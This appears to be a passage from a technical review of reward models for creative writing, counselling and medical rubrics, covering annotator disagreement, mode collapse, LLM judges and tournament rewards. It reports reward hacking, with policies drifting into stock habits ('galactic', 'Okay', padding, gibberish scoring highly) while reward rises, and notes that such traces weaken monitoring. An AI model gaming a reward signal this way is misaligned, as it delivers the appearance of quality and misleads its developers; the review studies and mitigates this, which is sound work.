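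Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division in five older datasets, with 101 readers and 1,471 stories. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and how much the mood varies. They then grouped readers by which features mattered most. Most lay readers fell into a group that gave more weight to readability and sentence structure, while most critics and professional writers fell into one that gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm and emotion. Literature students were split between the two. However, the lay readers and the experts came from different datasets and had read different stories, which may explain some of the division.

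### One score for opposed tastes

Marco and colleagues reject the assumption, made in many studies, that disagreement between readers is noise around a common standard. More labels would average out noise, but if two groups of readers want different things, the average score reflects neither group's preferences.

Suppose half of the annotators are experts and half are general readers, and they compare three stories. One is literary, one is plain, and one is a compromise. The table gives the share who choose the first story in each pair:

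| Pair | Experts | General readers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise or plain | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Compromise or literary | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Literary or plain | 95% | 5% | 50% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the last column gives the literary and plain stories equal rewards and the compromise a reward 0.2 higher, although 80% of the experts prefer the literary story and 80% of the general readers prefer the plain one.

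Even with unlimited data, the reward model could also predict only 53% of these choices correctly, while a model that knew the reader's group could predict about 88%. Low accuracy on a benchmark of stories may therefore mean that the reward model has missed what readers like, or that the labels come from readers who like different things.

When the groups differ in size, the larger group's preference determines which story scores highest. If 90% of the annotators were general readers, the plain story would score highest and the experts would get the story they like least. Something similar probably happens with Reddit votes, where a story that a minority loves gets fewer votes than one that most visitors enjoy.

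The general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues hardly agreed with one another, so they may not share one taste. In that case, separate reward models for trained writers and general readers would help the trained writers more. The alternative is to predict each person's choices. For this purpose, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected *LiteraryTaste*, a dataset of 60 people's preferences over pairs of short creative texts. However, a personal reward model needs comparisons from the person it serves, and someone who asks a chatbot for a single story has not provided any.

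## Stories and counselling: what happens when training on preferences continues

LitBench's best reward models picked the story with more votes in 78% of pairs, but those stories already existed. During training, the policy keeps writing new ones, which can expose faults in the reward model that a fixed test misses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model against a LitBench reward model for 200 steps, and in a second task against a reward model of psychologists' preferences. In both tasks the reward kept rising, while scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell.

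### Rising rewards and falling scores

Both runs started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a reasoning model that its developers had already trained as an assistant. At each step the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the update favoured answers that scored above the average for their prompt. The story prompts came from LitBench. The counselling prompts were 10,000 excerpts from real conversations, and the policy wrote the counsellor's next reply. The counselling reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations.

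During training, Baldo and colleagues tested the policy on two benchmarks that were not part of the reward. For EQ-Bench Creative Writing, the policy wrote 96 stories, and a judge model rated them on 22 criteria, giving a score out of 100. For MindEval, it counselled 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and a judge model rated each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

The story score peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by step 200. The counselling score fell from 3.69 to 3.37. Picking the best of several checkpoints exaggerates the peak a little, because the highest score is partly luck. Two other judge models scored the same counselling conversations, and their scores also fell, by 0.31 and 0.54, so the counselling result doesn't depend on a single judge.

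About half of the fall in the counselling score came from one criterion, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The score on that criterion fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 in the last quarter of training, while the score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

### "Galactic" stories and "Okay" replies

By the end of training, almost all of the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. As with ChatGPT's goblins, neither word is a fault in a single answer, and the reward model scored each answer separately.

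The counselling replies also became longer and often combined several habits, such as opening with "Okay" and closing with a question that offered two options. In one conversation, a person said that they had met their wife after her dentist's appointment and had ice cream with her. The policy's reply treated this as the story of how the couple first met and asked what she was like "on that first date".

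The habits also appeared in the reasoning traces, which the reward model never scored. The share of traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the story prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, possibly because the update strengthens the trace along with the answer, as in R1's training. Naming the forum may also have helped the policy write more like the stories the forum's readers vote for. Baldo and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. Developers who read traces to monitor a model learn less from traces full of stock phrases.

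### Dynalize: adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts points for recurring flaws as they appear. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for flaws in the answers that scored above their group's average. Flaws in low-scoring answers need no penalty because the update already makes those answers less probable. GLM 5.2 describes each flaw precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single answer.

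Dynalize adds at most one new penalty per round. It requires evidence of the flaw in answers to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects any flaw that an existing penalty already covers. A smaller language model then checks every rollout against the current list. When none of the rollouts in a step triggers a penalty, Dynalize removes it. The reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of penalties triggered

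with λ set to 0.5. Suppose one story scores 12.2 and triggers three penalties, while another scores 10.9 and triggers none. The first story's reward is 12.2 − 1.5 = 10.7, so the second story now wins by 0.2. With only two penalties, the first would have kept 11.2 and stayed ahead. A habit that raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 is therefore still worth keeping, unless it triggers more than one penalty. In Bradley-Terry terms, each penalty cancels the lead of an answer that the reward model expects 62% of people to prefer.

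The policies trained with Dynalize did better on both benchmarks, although their reward-model scores were lower:

| | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

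Dynalize's best story score is 3.2 points higher than the ordinary run's peak, where a developer watching the benchmark could have stopped training. At step 200, the gap is 5.7 points. In counselling, replies from the ordinary run showed more than four of the listed flaws on average, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. Reducing these flaws lowered the policy's reward-model score by only 0.08 points.

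Dynalize can only respond to habits that have already appeared, so "okay" spread just as it had in the ordinary run until a penalty covered it. After being penalized, common habits persisted at a low rate, while rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

### What the penalties punished

GLM 5.2's list for stories includes a sheep whose existence keeps a continent from being destroyed, villains who change sides after one short speech, and endings with several epilogues. Three entries concern length, and one describes stories of more than 2,500 words, over four times the average in LitBench's test set. Balancing LitBench's training pairs for length evidently didn't prevent such long stories, probably because they are the kind of unfamiliar text that Gao and colleagues blame for falls in true reward.

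Some of the penalties are more debatable. One applies to stories that include logs or official documents, and another to stories whose invented world is an allegory for an emotion, though good writers do both. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counselling penalties are for explanations that the patient did not ask for. If all five are active, a response could lose 2.5 points instead of 0.5 for a single long explanation.

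Dynalize therefore replaces some of the readers' and psychologists' preferences with a language model's judgement, here GLM 5.2's, of what counts as a flaw. GLM 5.2 also produced the benchmark scores in the table, so it graded policies trained to avoid what it classes as flaws. In counselling, the two other judges also scored Dynalize higher late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 was the only judge for the stories. Baldo and colleagues report no comparison in which psychologists or readers judged the finished models, so it is still unclear whether people would prefer the Dynalize versions.

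### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues tried two other possible remedies in counselling. In the first, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward was the reward model's average score for them. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it could in principle have given a lower score to a fourth "Okay" in a row. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. GLM 5.2 found some of the same habits as before, such as asking several questions at once.

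The second remedy was to correct the reward model. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from rollouts, each pairing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original training data, trained a new reward model and started again with a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell.

According to Baldo and colleagues, the new policy's habits were mostly different. Some replies were now abrupt sign-offs such as "Night." or "Talk soon.", almost the opposite of the long-winded replies the new pairs had marked down. Other habits, including stacked questions and repeating the patient's words, appeared on both the old and new lists.

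On held-out preference pairs, the old reward model was right 78.48% of the time and the new one 78.61%. A developer looking only at this test would have concluded that the correction changed almost nothing and had no warning that either reward model would fail in training.

The experiment doesn't rule out the older remedy of collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes, which Christiano and colleagues used for Pong, because a language model's penalties determined the labels for the 15,000 pairs and the researchers retrained the reward model only once. Repeated rounds of comparisons by psychologists might work better, though their time is expensive.

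### Combining several reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit one model's mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed cautious ways to combine them. One uses the lowest score, and another reduces the reward when the scores vary widely, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains.

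Suppose three reward models give one story scores of 12, 12 and 6, and another 10, 10 and 10. The averages are equal, but ranking by the lowest score puts the second story first. Using the lowest score helps if the first two models share an error that the third lacks. If all three overrate stories about galactic empires, their scores will agree and the policy will still learn to write such stories.

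Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than just separate fine-tuning runs. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because every member made similar errors. Ensembles also need more computing resources to run, although *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less demanding versions in which the members share most of their weights. Baldo and colleagues did not compare Dynalize with an ensemble.

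### Good stories that resemble each other

The "galactic" stories are an extreme case of a common problem that researchers call mode collapse. After preference training, a model's answers to the same request tend to become more alike, even when each one is good. The name refers to the model's most probable answer, or mode, which it keeps returning to. This matters little to someone who asks for one story, but a teacher whose 30 pupils all ask for a story about a dragon will notice it.

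Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training. They generated 16 stories per prompt and estimated how many were effectively different in meaning. The base model, before any assistant training, produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, and the finished models produced about 2.6. The finished models used a wider variety of words, so they were telling similar stories in different words. An LLM judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

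### Typicality bias

One explanation is that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and show how it could reduce variety even if the reward model and the training algorithm work perfectly. They split the reward into the answer's true quality q and a bonus for familiarity:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

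Here π₀ is the starting model, which gives conventional text a higher probability, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is again the price of drifting from the starting model. Without the bias, α is zero and the exponent is 1, so two equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α raises the exponent and shifts probability towards the more typical answer.

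Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, which makes the exponent 5. The starting model writes one of two equally good stories 60% of the time and the other 40%. Raising both numbers to the fifth power gives 0.078 and 0.010, so after training the model writes the first story about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. This shift comes from a slight preference for the familiar.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, using 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, so some of this apparent bias may be a preference for better writing. HelpSteer also contains general requests, for which users often want a conventional answer, so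 the estimates may not apply to fiction.

These estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as an average per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 500-token story, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of only about 0.001. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be 1.01, which is barely any sharpening. With β at 0.001, as in the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, it would be about 2.1. For a 20-token joke with β at 0.1, it would be about 1.3. The bias could therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the length of the answer and the penalty on drift.

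Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether LLM judges trained on human preferences pick up the same bias towards predictable text. In two families of small models, training made the models' own stories more predictable, by 7 to 9% per token in one family and about 24% in the other, but hardly changed how often they preferred the more predictable of two stories when judging. The trained judges had other faults. When asked which text was "more creative", one chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time.

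### Other causes of lost variety

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) instead blames the KL penalty, which leads the policy to overweight majority opinions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that with common settings, such as a small β, the training objective itself favours a narrow range of answers. These accounts are compatible with typicality bias because, in the exponent 1 + α/β, α comes from the annotators and β from the algorithm.

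Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one with weight a that rewards variety and one with weight b that rewards staying close to what the starting model would write. The exponent then becomes (b + α)/a. A developer who knew α could cancel the bias by setting b to a − α, which would bring the exponent back to 1.

Variety can also disappear when training doesn't use human preferences. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes how this happens when a program rewards every correct solution equally. A method that is slightly more common at the start appears in more rollouts, gets reinforced more often and becomes even more common. Training can't reinforce a method that no rollout uses, so rare methods eventually stop appearing. If a policy uses a method 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of including it. At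 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%.

In Olmo 3, much of the loss of variety came before preference training. One version learned to imitate reasoning traces from just two other models, which removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Preference training with DPO then removed only another 4%. A second version started from the first one after its imitation stage and learned from a broader set of examples, which restored some of the variety. DPO then removed 23% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determines at which stage variety disappears.

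Other studies reached different results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), preference training of a small Llama model didn't reduce the number of answers that differed in ways relevant to the task, and sometimes increased it. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each study defines a different answer.

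### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. Even if the model always gives its most probable response, that response is now a set of different jokes. The researchers compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five:

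| | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: measured variety (out of 100) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Stories: quality marked by an LLM judge | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: measured variety (out of 100) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes: variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

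For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. For stories, people noticed a clear difference only when the request also mentioned probabilities. Story quality fell slightly with either method.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no general advantage in asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's first 50 answers scored 89.8% for coverage when the prompt asked for all the answers, and 84.3% when it also asked for probabilities. With different instructions, the two methods did about equally well.

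Karouzos and colleagues argue that changing how people use a finished model can't fix the loss of variety on its own. Their evidence is that turning off the model's reasoning left variety almost unchanged, but they did not test asking for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues did, on a Tulu model with 70 billion weights. Its variety score fell from 22.5% before any assistant training to 5.3% after DPO. Asking for several answers with probabilities raised it to about 15%, or two thirds of the original level.

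## Creative writing with judges that compare and explain

Dynalize used a language model to name flaws that a story reward model had missed. Developers can also leave all of the judging to a language model. Some generative reward models write their own criteria for each request before they assess the answers. A conventional reward model can give a padded answer a higher score without showing why. A judge that has to explain what the padding adds may be less likely to reward it. *UniCreative* (2026) makes this argument for creative writing and adds that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without another text for comparison.

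### DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of this kind, DeepSeek-GRM, built at DeepSeek. It has 27 billion weights. It reads a request with one or more answers, writes principles for judging the answers, criticises them by those principles and scores each from 1 to 10.

A pilot test showed that the principles helped only if they were good. On difficult chat pairs, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without written principles and 75.9% with principles it had made up. When it used only principles that had led to correct verdicts, it reached 77.8%. A smaller Gemma model rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Choosing principles by their results inflates the scores, but the test suggested that learning to write better principles was worthwhile.

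DeepSeek-GRM was first trained to imitate sampled judgements whose verdicts matched known preferences. It was then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of +1 when it gave the highest score to the answer known to be best and −1 otherwise. The preference label served as an answer key, so the reward for judging was verifiable. The reward did not depend on whether the critique was sound, the same weakness that DeepSeek later addressed in its proof verifier by adding a meta-verifier.

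Each run of the judge can produce different principles and scores, so developers can add the scores from several runs. Adding 32 scores from 1 to 10 gives a total between 32 and 320, which can separate answers that would tie on a ten-point scale. A conventional reward model would return the same score on all 32 runs. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% over four benchmarks with one sampled judgement, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. When a second reward model selected the sounder half of the 32, the average reached 72.8%.

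A conventional reward model trained on compatible data from the same starting model scored 68.6%, about four points below Liu and colleagues' judge, but it was better at questions with checkable answers. They did not train a policy against their judge, and a benchmark can't show whether the judge would have been harder to exploit than the conventional model.

### Writing-Zero

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, took that step at Alibaba, mainly with Chinese texts. Their judge always reads two answers. It writes criteria for the request, compares the answers and scores each between 0 and 10.

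To train the judge, the researchers started with 30,000 preference pairs about writing and used a conventional reward model to select about 10,000 in which one answer seemed clearly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote critiques for 1,000 of these pairs, judging each in both orders. It favoured the first answer about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only the 500 pairs that it judged correctly in both orders. They trained the judge to imitate these critiques, then trained it further with GRPO. The judge earned the full reward of 1 if it scored the preferred answer at least two points higher than the other, and a proportionate share for a smaller lead. For example, it earned 0.25 for scoring the preferred answer 7.5 and the other 7.0. If it scored the other answer higher, it lost a full point.

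The judge was less accurate on held-out pairs than the conventional reward model it was meant to replace. It picked the preferred text in 57.5% of creative pairs, compared with 64.7% for a conventional model trained on all 200,000 of the company's preference pairs. On everyday messages and posts, the judge scored 54.8% and the conventional model 62.8%. The judge was trained on much less data, and the researchers stopped its training early. By then, it judged more than 95% of the sampled pairs either right every time or wrong every time, and such pairs provide no training signal for GRPO.

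A comparison needs a second text, and for a new story there is no obvious one. Jia and colleagues have the policy write a group of answers to each prompt, then pick one at random as the reference for the others. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. They use these scores directly as advantages, without subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation as GRPO does. A random reference is about as likely to win as to lose, so the advantages average out near zero over many groups. The researchers had considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference, but an improving policy soon surpasses it.

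If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly every answer gets the same reward. The researchers therefore skipped lopsided groups, keeping a group of 16 answers only if between 4 and 12 of them beat the reference. In every kept group, a judge that ranked the answers consistently would give the best four +1, so the policy would learn nothing about which of those four was best. The filter would also discard seven groups in 16.

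The low accuracy is less damaging than it looks. If a judge is right 57.5% of the time, the better of two answers earns an average of

0.575 × 1 + 0.425 × (−1) = 0.15

instead of 1. That is a weak push in the right direction, and over thousands of comparisons it can still add up. Like the noise that Gao and colleagues described, scattered errors mostly slow the learning, so a judge with many of them could train a better writer than one with fewer errors that all favour long answers.

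### Better writing, or less padding?

Jia and colleagues trained two models with the judge. Writing-Zero started from a base model with no assistant training, as R1-Zero had, and Writing-R1 from a reasoning model that had already learned from examples. Each had a counterpart trained with GRPO against the conventional reward model:

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
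| Base model, conventional reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Reasoning model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Reasoning model, conventional reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests rank the rewards differently. In WritingBench, a language model marks each text against written criteria, and this judge gave its highest score, 8.87, to a model whose answers had degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish. The in-house test detected the problem, although its scorer was itself a conventional reward model. That scorer had been trained on human preferences on the test's own requests, which probably helped more than any explanation would have.

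People compared answers to 166 requests. They preferred Writing-R1 to the reasoning model it started from in 47 cases, preferred the earlier model in 13 and called the rest ties. Against the model trained on the conventional reward, Writing-R1 won 28, lost 18 and tied 120. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would come up by chance nearly one time in five. The published human results don't cover Writing-Zero, for which the difference in automatic scores was much larger.

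The evidence on padding is clearer. The base model trained on the conventional reward wrote answers 45% longer than Writing-Zero's, with about seven times as much text explaining or praising its own work. In one example from the stronger pair of models, a user asked for a message using food metaphors to comfort a friend after a break-up. The conventionally trained model added an analysis of its metaphors, while Writing-R1 wrote only the message. But when a user asked for a farewell card for a cat, both models added notes on why their card worked.

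These comparisons changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so the improvement could come from either. Li and colleagues, who used screenwriters' preferences and borrowed the random reference, separated the two effects better by training story models with the same optimisation method but different reward models. People preferred the version trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time. That judge was also 14 percentage points more accurate than a conventional reward model of the same size. Fein and colleagues had found no such advantage on Reddit stories, so writing out reasons doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate.

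### Preferences that go round in a circle

Comparisons can also express something that one score per answer cannot. Suppose three readers rank three stories:

| Reader | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that agreed with each majority would need

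r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)

which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these votes best with three equal scores. It then predicts an even split for every pair, when the real split is two to one. A single reader can have circular preferences too, for instance by choosing whichever story is better on two out of three among plot, style and humour.

A general preference model avoids the contradiction by placing answers around a circle instead of along a line. In the simplest version, the score of one answer over another is the sine of the angle between them:

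s(A over B) = sin(angle of A − angle of B)

With C at 0°, B at 120° and A at 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87, which the logistic function turns into a 70% chance of winning. Several circles can represent different qualities, and their scores add up. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows that any fixed number of circles cannot represent some patterns. On a single circle, for example, no fourth story could beat A, B and C, because a story beats only those in the half-circle behind it, and no half-circle contains all three.

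Training usually turns the comparisons back into one number per answer. In a group with one story of each kind, every story wins once and loses once, so the update favours none of them, just as it would with equal scores. But if most rollouts resemble A, a story like C beats most of the group and becomes more common, and then stories like B start to win. The policy could keep moving from one style to another without ever reaching a best story, because these preferences don't have one. That movement might preserve some variety.

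### Keeping several qualities apart

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy against a general preference model with three circles. They interpret the circles roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each circle, the method measures how strongly each answer beats the others on average, then standardises the result within the group to get an advantage, as GRPO does with rewards. It then adds the three advantages, with weights that depend on the prompt.

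Standardising each circle separately keeps one quality from dominating the others. In a group of eight, no answer's advantage on any circle can exceed about 2.65, however extreme the answer is, so losses on the other two circles can outweigh a gain from length alone. The method also tracks how much of the variation between answers comes from each circle. When one circle's share grows too far beyond its starting value, the method lowers that circle's weight and raises the KL penalty.

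A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained with this method, won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length. GRPO with a conventional reward model trained on the same preference data won 41.9% and produced longer answers. The gap on WildBench was much smaller, at 38.0 against 35.4. The monitor's benefit on AlpacaEval grew during training, from 3.7 points in the third pass through the prompts to 8.7 in the fifth. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers, and the prompts were general requests, so the result may not hold for readers of fiction.

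Circular preferences probably explain little of the gain. A single circle can represent the cycle between A, B and C, but the method scored only 44.2% with one circle, and most of the improvement came when more were added. Standardising the circles separately exaggerates trivial differences, just as GRPO's division by the spread does. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the method also amplifies any bias in the preference model and can't supply a quality that the model doesn't represent.

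### Tournaments

In *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, the judge instead compares each new answer with a small set of reference answers. The researchers collect these before training, and they range from poor to good. The reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. With ten references, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by 0.1, whereas in Writing-Zero it flips the reward from +1 to −1. The method clearly outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

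Fixed references keep the standard steady, but once the policy beats every reference, all its answers earn 1 and it has nothing left to learn from, which is the problem Jia and colleagues wanted to avoid. A policy can also learn tricks that work against a fixed reference. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, found that reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples without a reference answer and about 4,000 with one.

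Other methods let the rollouts compete with each other. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks a group of N answers by tournament and sets

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

counting the winner's rank as 0. Five answers then earn 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.5 whether all five are dreadful or all five are excellent, so the reward can't show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which applies tournaments to long texts, warns that its reward curve is no guide to convergence and relies on outside tests instead. A conventional reward model's rising score can be misleading, as Gao and colleagues showed, but a tournament gives developers no such score at all. The outside test then has to be one that gibberish can't pass.

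### How strong the judge must be

A judge drawn from the same model as the policy costs little extra to build, but may not be good enough. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, tested this at Meta by training a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights against different judges. The problems were mathematical, with final answers too complex for simple programs to check. The judges saw no reference solutions. This table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions:

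| Source of the reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 35.7% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion (same model as the policy) | 38.8% |
| The same, after training as a judge | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 41.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 41.9% |
| The same, after training as a judge | 43.4% |

The policy improved even when the judge was only as strong as the policy itself, and it improved more with a stronger judge. The 120-billion-parameter model did no better as a judge than the 32-billion-parameter one. Training raised the larger Qwen judge's accuracy from 70% to 81% but left the smaller one at about 57%, so training may not be able to fix a weak judge. Judges trained on another model's answers became more accurate on that model's answers but did not make the policy any better.

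The results for creative writing were less clear. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged pairs of its own answers, its score on the creative part of Arena-Hard rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. Two conventional reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, raised it to 8.4% and 15.8%, so the better one did about as well as self-judgement. Whitehouse and colleagues did not report results with a stronger judge for these tasks, so the evidence that judges should be stronger than the policy comes from mathematics, where a more capable model can work out which answer is right. It isn't obvious that the same model is better at judging stories.

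### When the judge admires nonsense

Even a much stronger judge may share the policy's blind spots. In 2025, Christoph Heilig found that language models praised incoherent literary prose. WritingBench also gave gibberish a high mark, and the small judge in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment called scrambled words more creative than the story they came from. Written reasons offer limited protection, because a judge can describe a meaningless metaphor as daring or a muddled scene as ambiguous.

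Training these judges on other models' judgments could spread such tastes from model to model. Writing-Zero first trained its judge to imitate Claude's critiques. Li and colleagues added machine-labelled pairs to their training data only when several leading models chose the same story as better, regardless of which story came first. This removes random errors, but if all the models favour the same kind of empty phrase, the training labels will favour it too.

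The best reply is that people often prefer the results. In Li and colleagues' human evaluation on 300 prompts, the story model beat the model it was trained from 72.4% of the time. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time, even though Gemini had written the critiques from which the judge first learned. That judge also learned from screenwriters' labels, but *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used neither human preferences nor a stronger teacher, and people still preferred its model's creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time.

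These results make it unlikely that shared blind spots ruin the method in general. They are weaker evidence about any particular fault because, as with the goblins, a preference between two texts can't be used to detect a habit they share. Such a fault could also get worse if the run continued after the evaluation ended.

Human writing can give the judge a standard that does not come from a language model. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that even strong judges can improve when they see a human-written reference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains its judge to score expert texts, such as prize-winning fiction, above the output of current models. This training needs no new annotation, but the judge may learn superficial differences between human and machine prose. Xia and colleagues suspected this of their reward model when they tried something similar.

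One comparison in *Aligning Autoresearch* suggests that such a judge can still miss simple features of a text. Training raised the policy's score from 2.8 to 8.2, against 10.0 for the human texts, but the proportion of dialogue stayed at 0.28, compared with 0.33 in the human texts. Adding rewards that a program calculates from surface features raised the proportion of dialogue to 0.30, but the judge's score stayed at 8.2.

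## Medical advice and research reports: written criteria in place of preferences

Some judges for creative writing write new criteria for every request. For medical advice and research reports, developers often set the criteria before training, because experts can write down more of what makes an answer good.

A single preference gives little information about such documents. Suppose a doctor compares two 3,000-word reports on treating a patient with kidney disease. One has better sources, but the other gets the dose right, so the doctor picks that one. Reading both takes 24 minutes at 250 words a minute, and the resulting label records only which report the doctor picked. A reward model needs many such pairs to learn that doses matter, and it may instead learn to reward something else the winning reports had in common.

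A rubric replaces the overall choice between responses with smaller questions, such as whether the dose is safe for someone with reduced kidney function. A judge can answer each question by checking for one thing, and the answers show where a response fell short.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Language models wrote the criteria, working from a reference answer to each question. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An LLM judge then marks each criterion as met or not, and

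reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

A mathematics problem with a checkable answer is the special case with a single criterion.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that total 5.3. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's figures, shows its steps and recommends the full 780 would meet criteria worth 2.4 if the judge accepts the working, so it would score 0.45 despite recommending a dose about five times too high.

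Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria at once and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the dose as decisive. This version did best overall, although it is harder to see how the judge reached its score.

### A fault that no criterion names

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks how to treat a twisted ankle. The rubric has three criteria, with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

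| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an X-ray if the person can't put weight on the foot | 3 | met | not met |
| Explains how to rest, cool and raise the ankle | 2 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 1 | met | met |
| Reward | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

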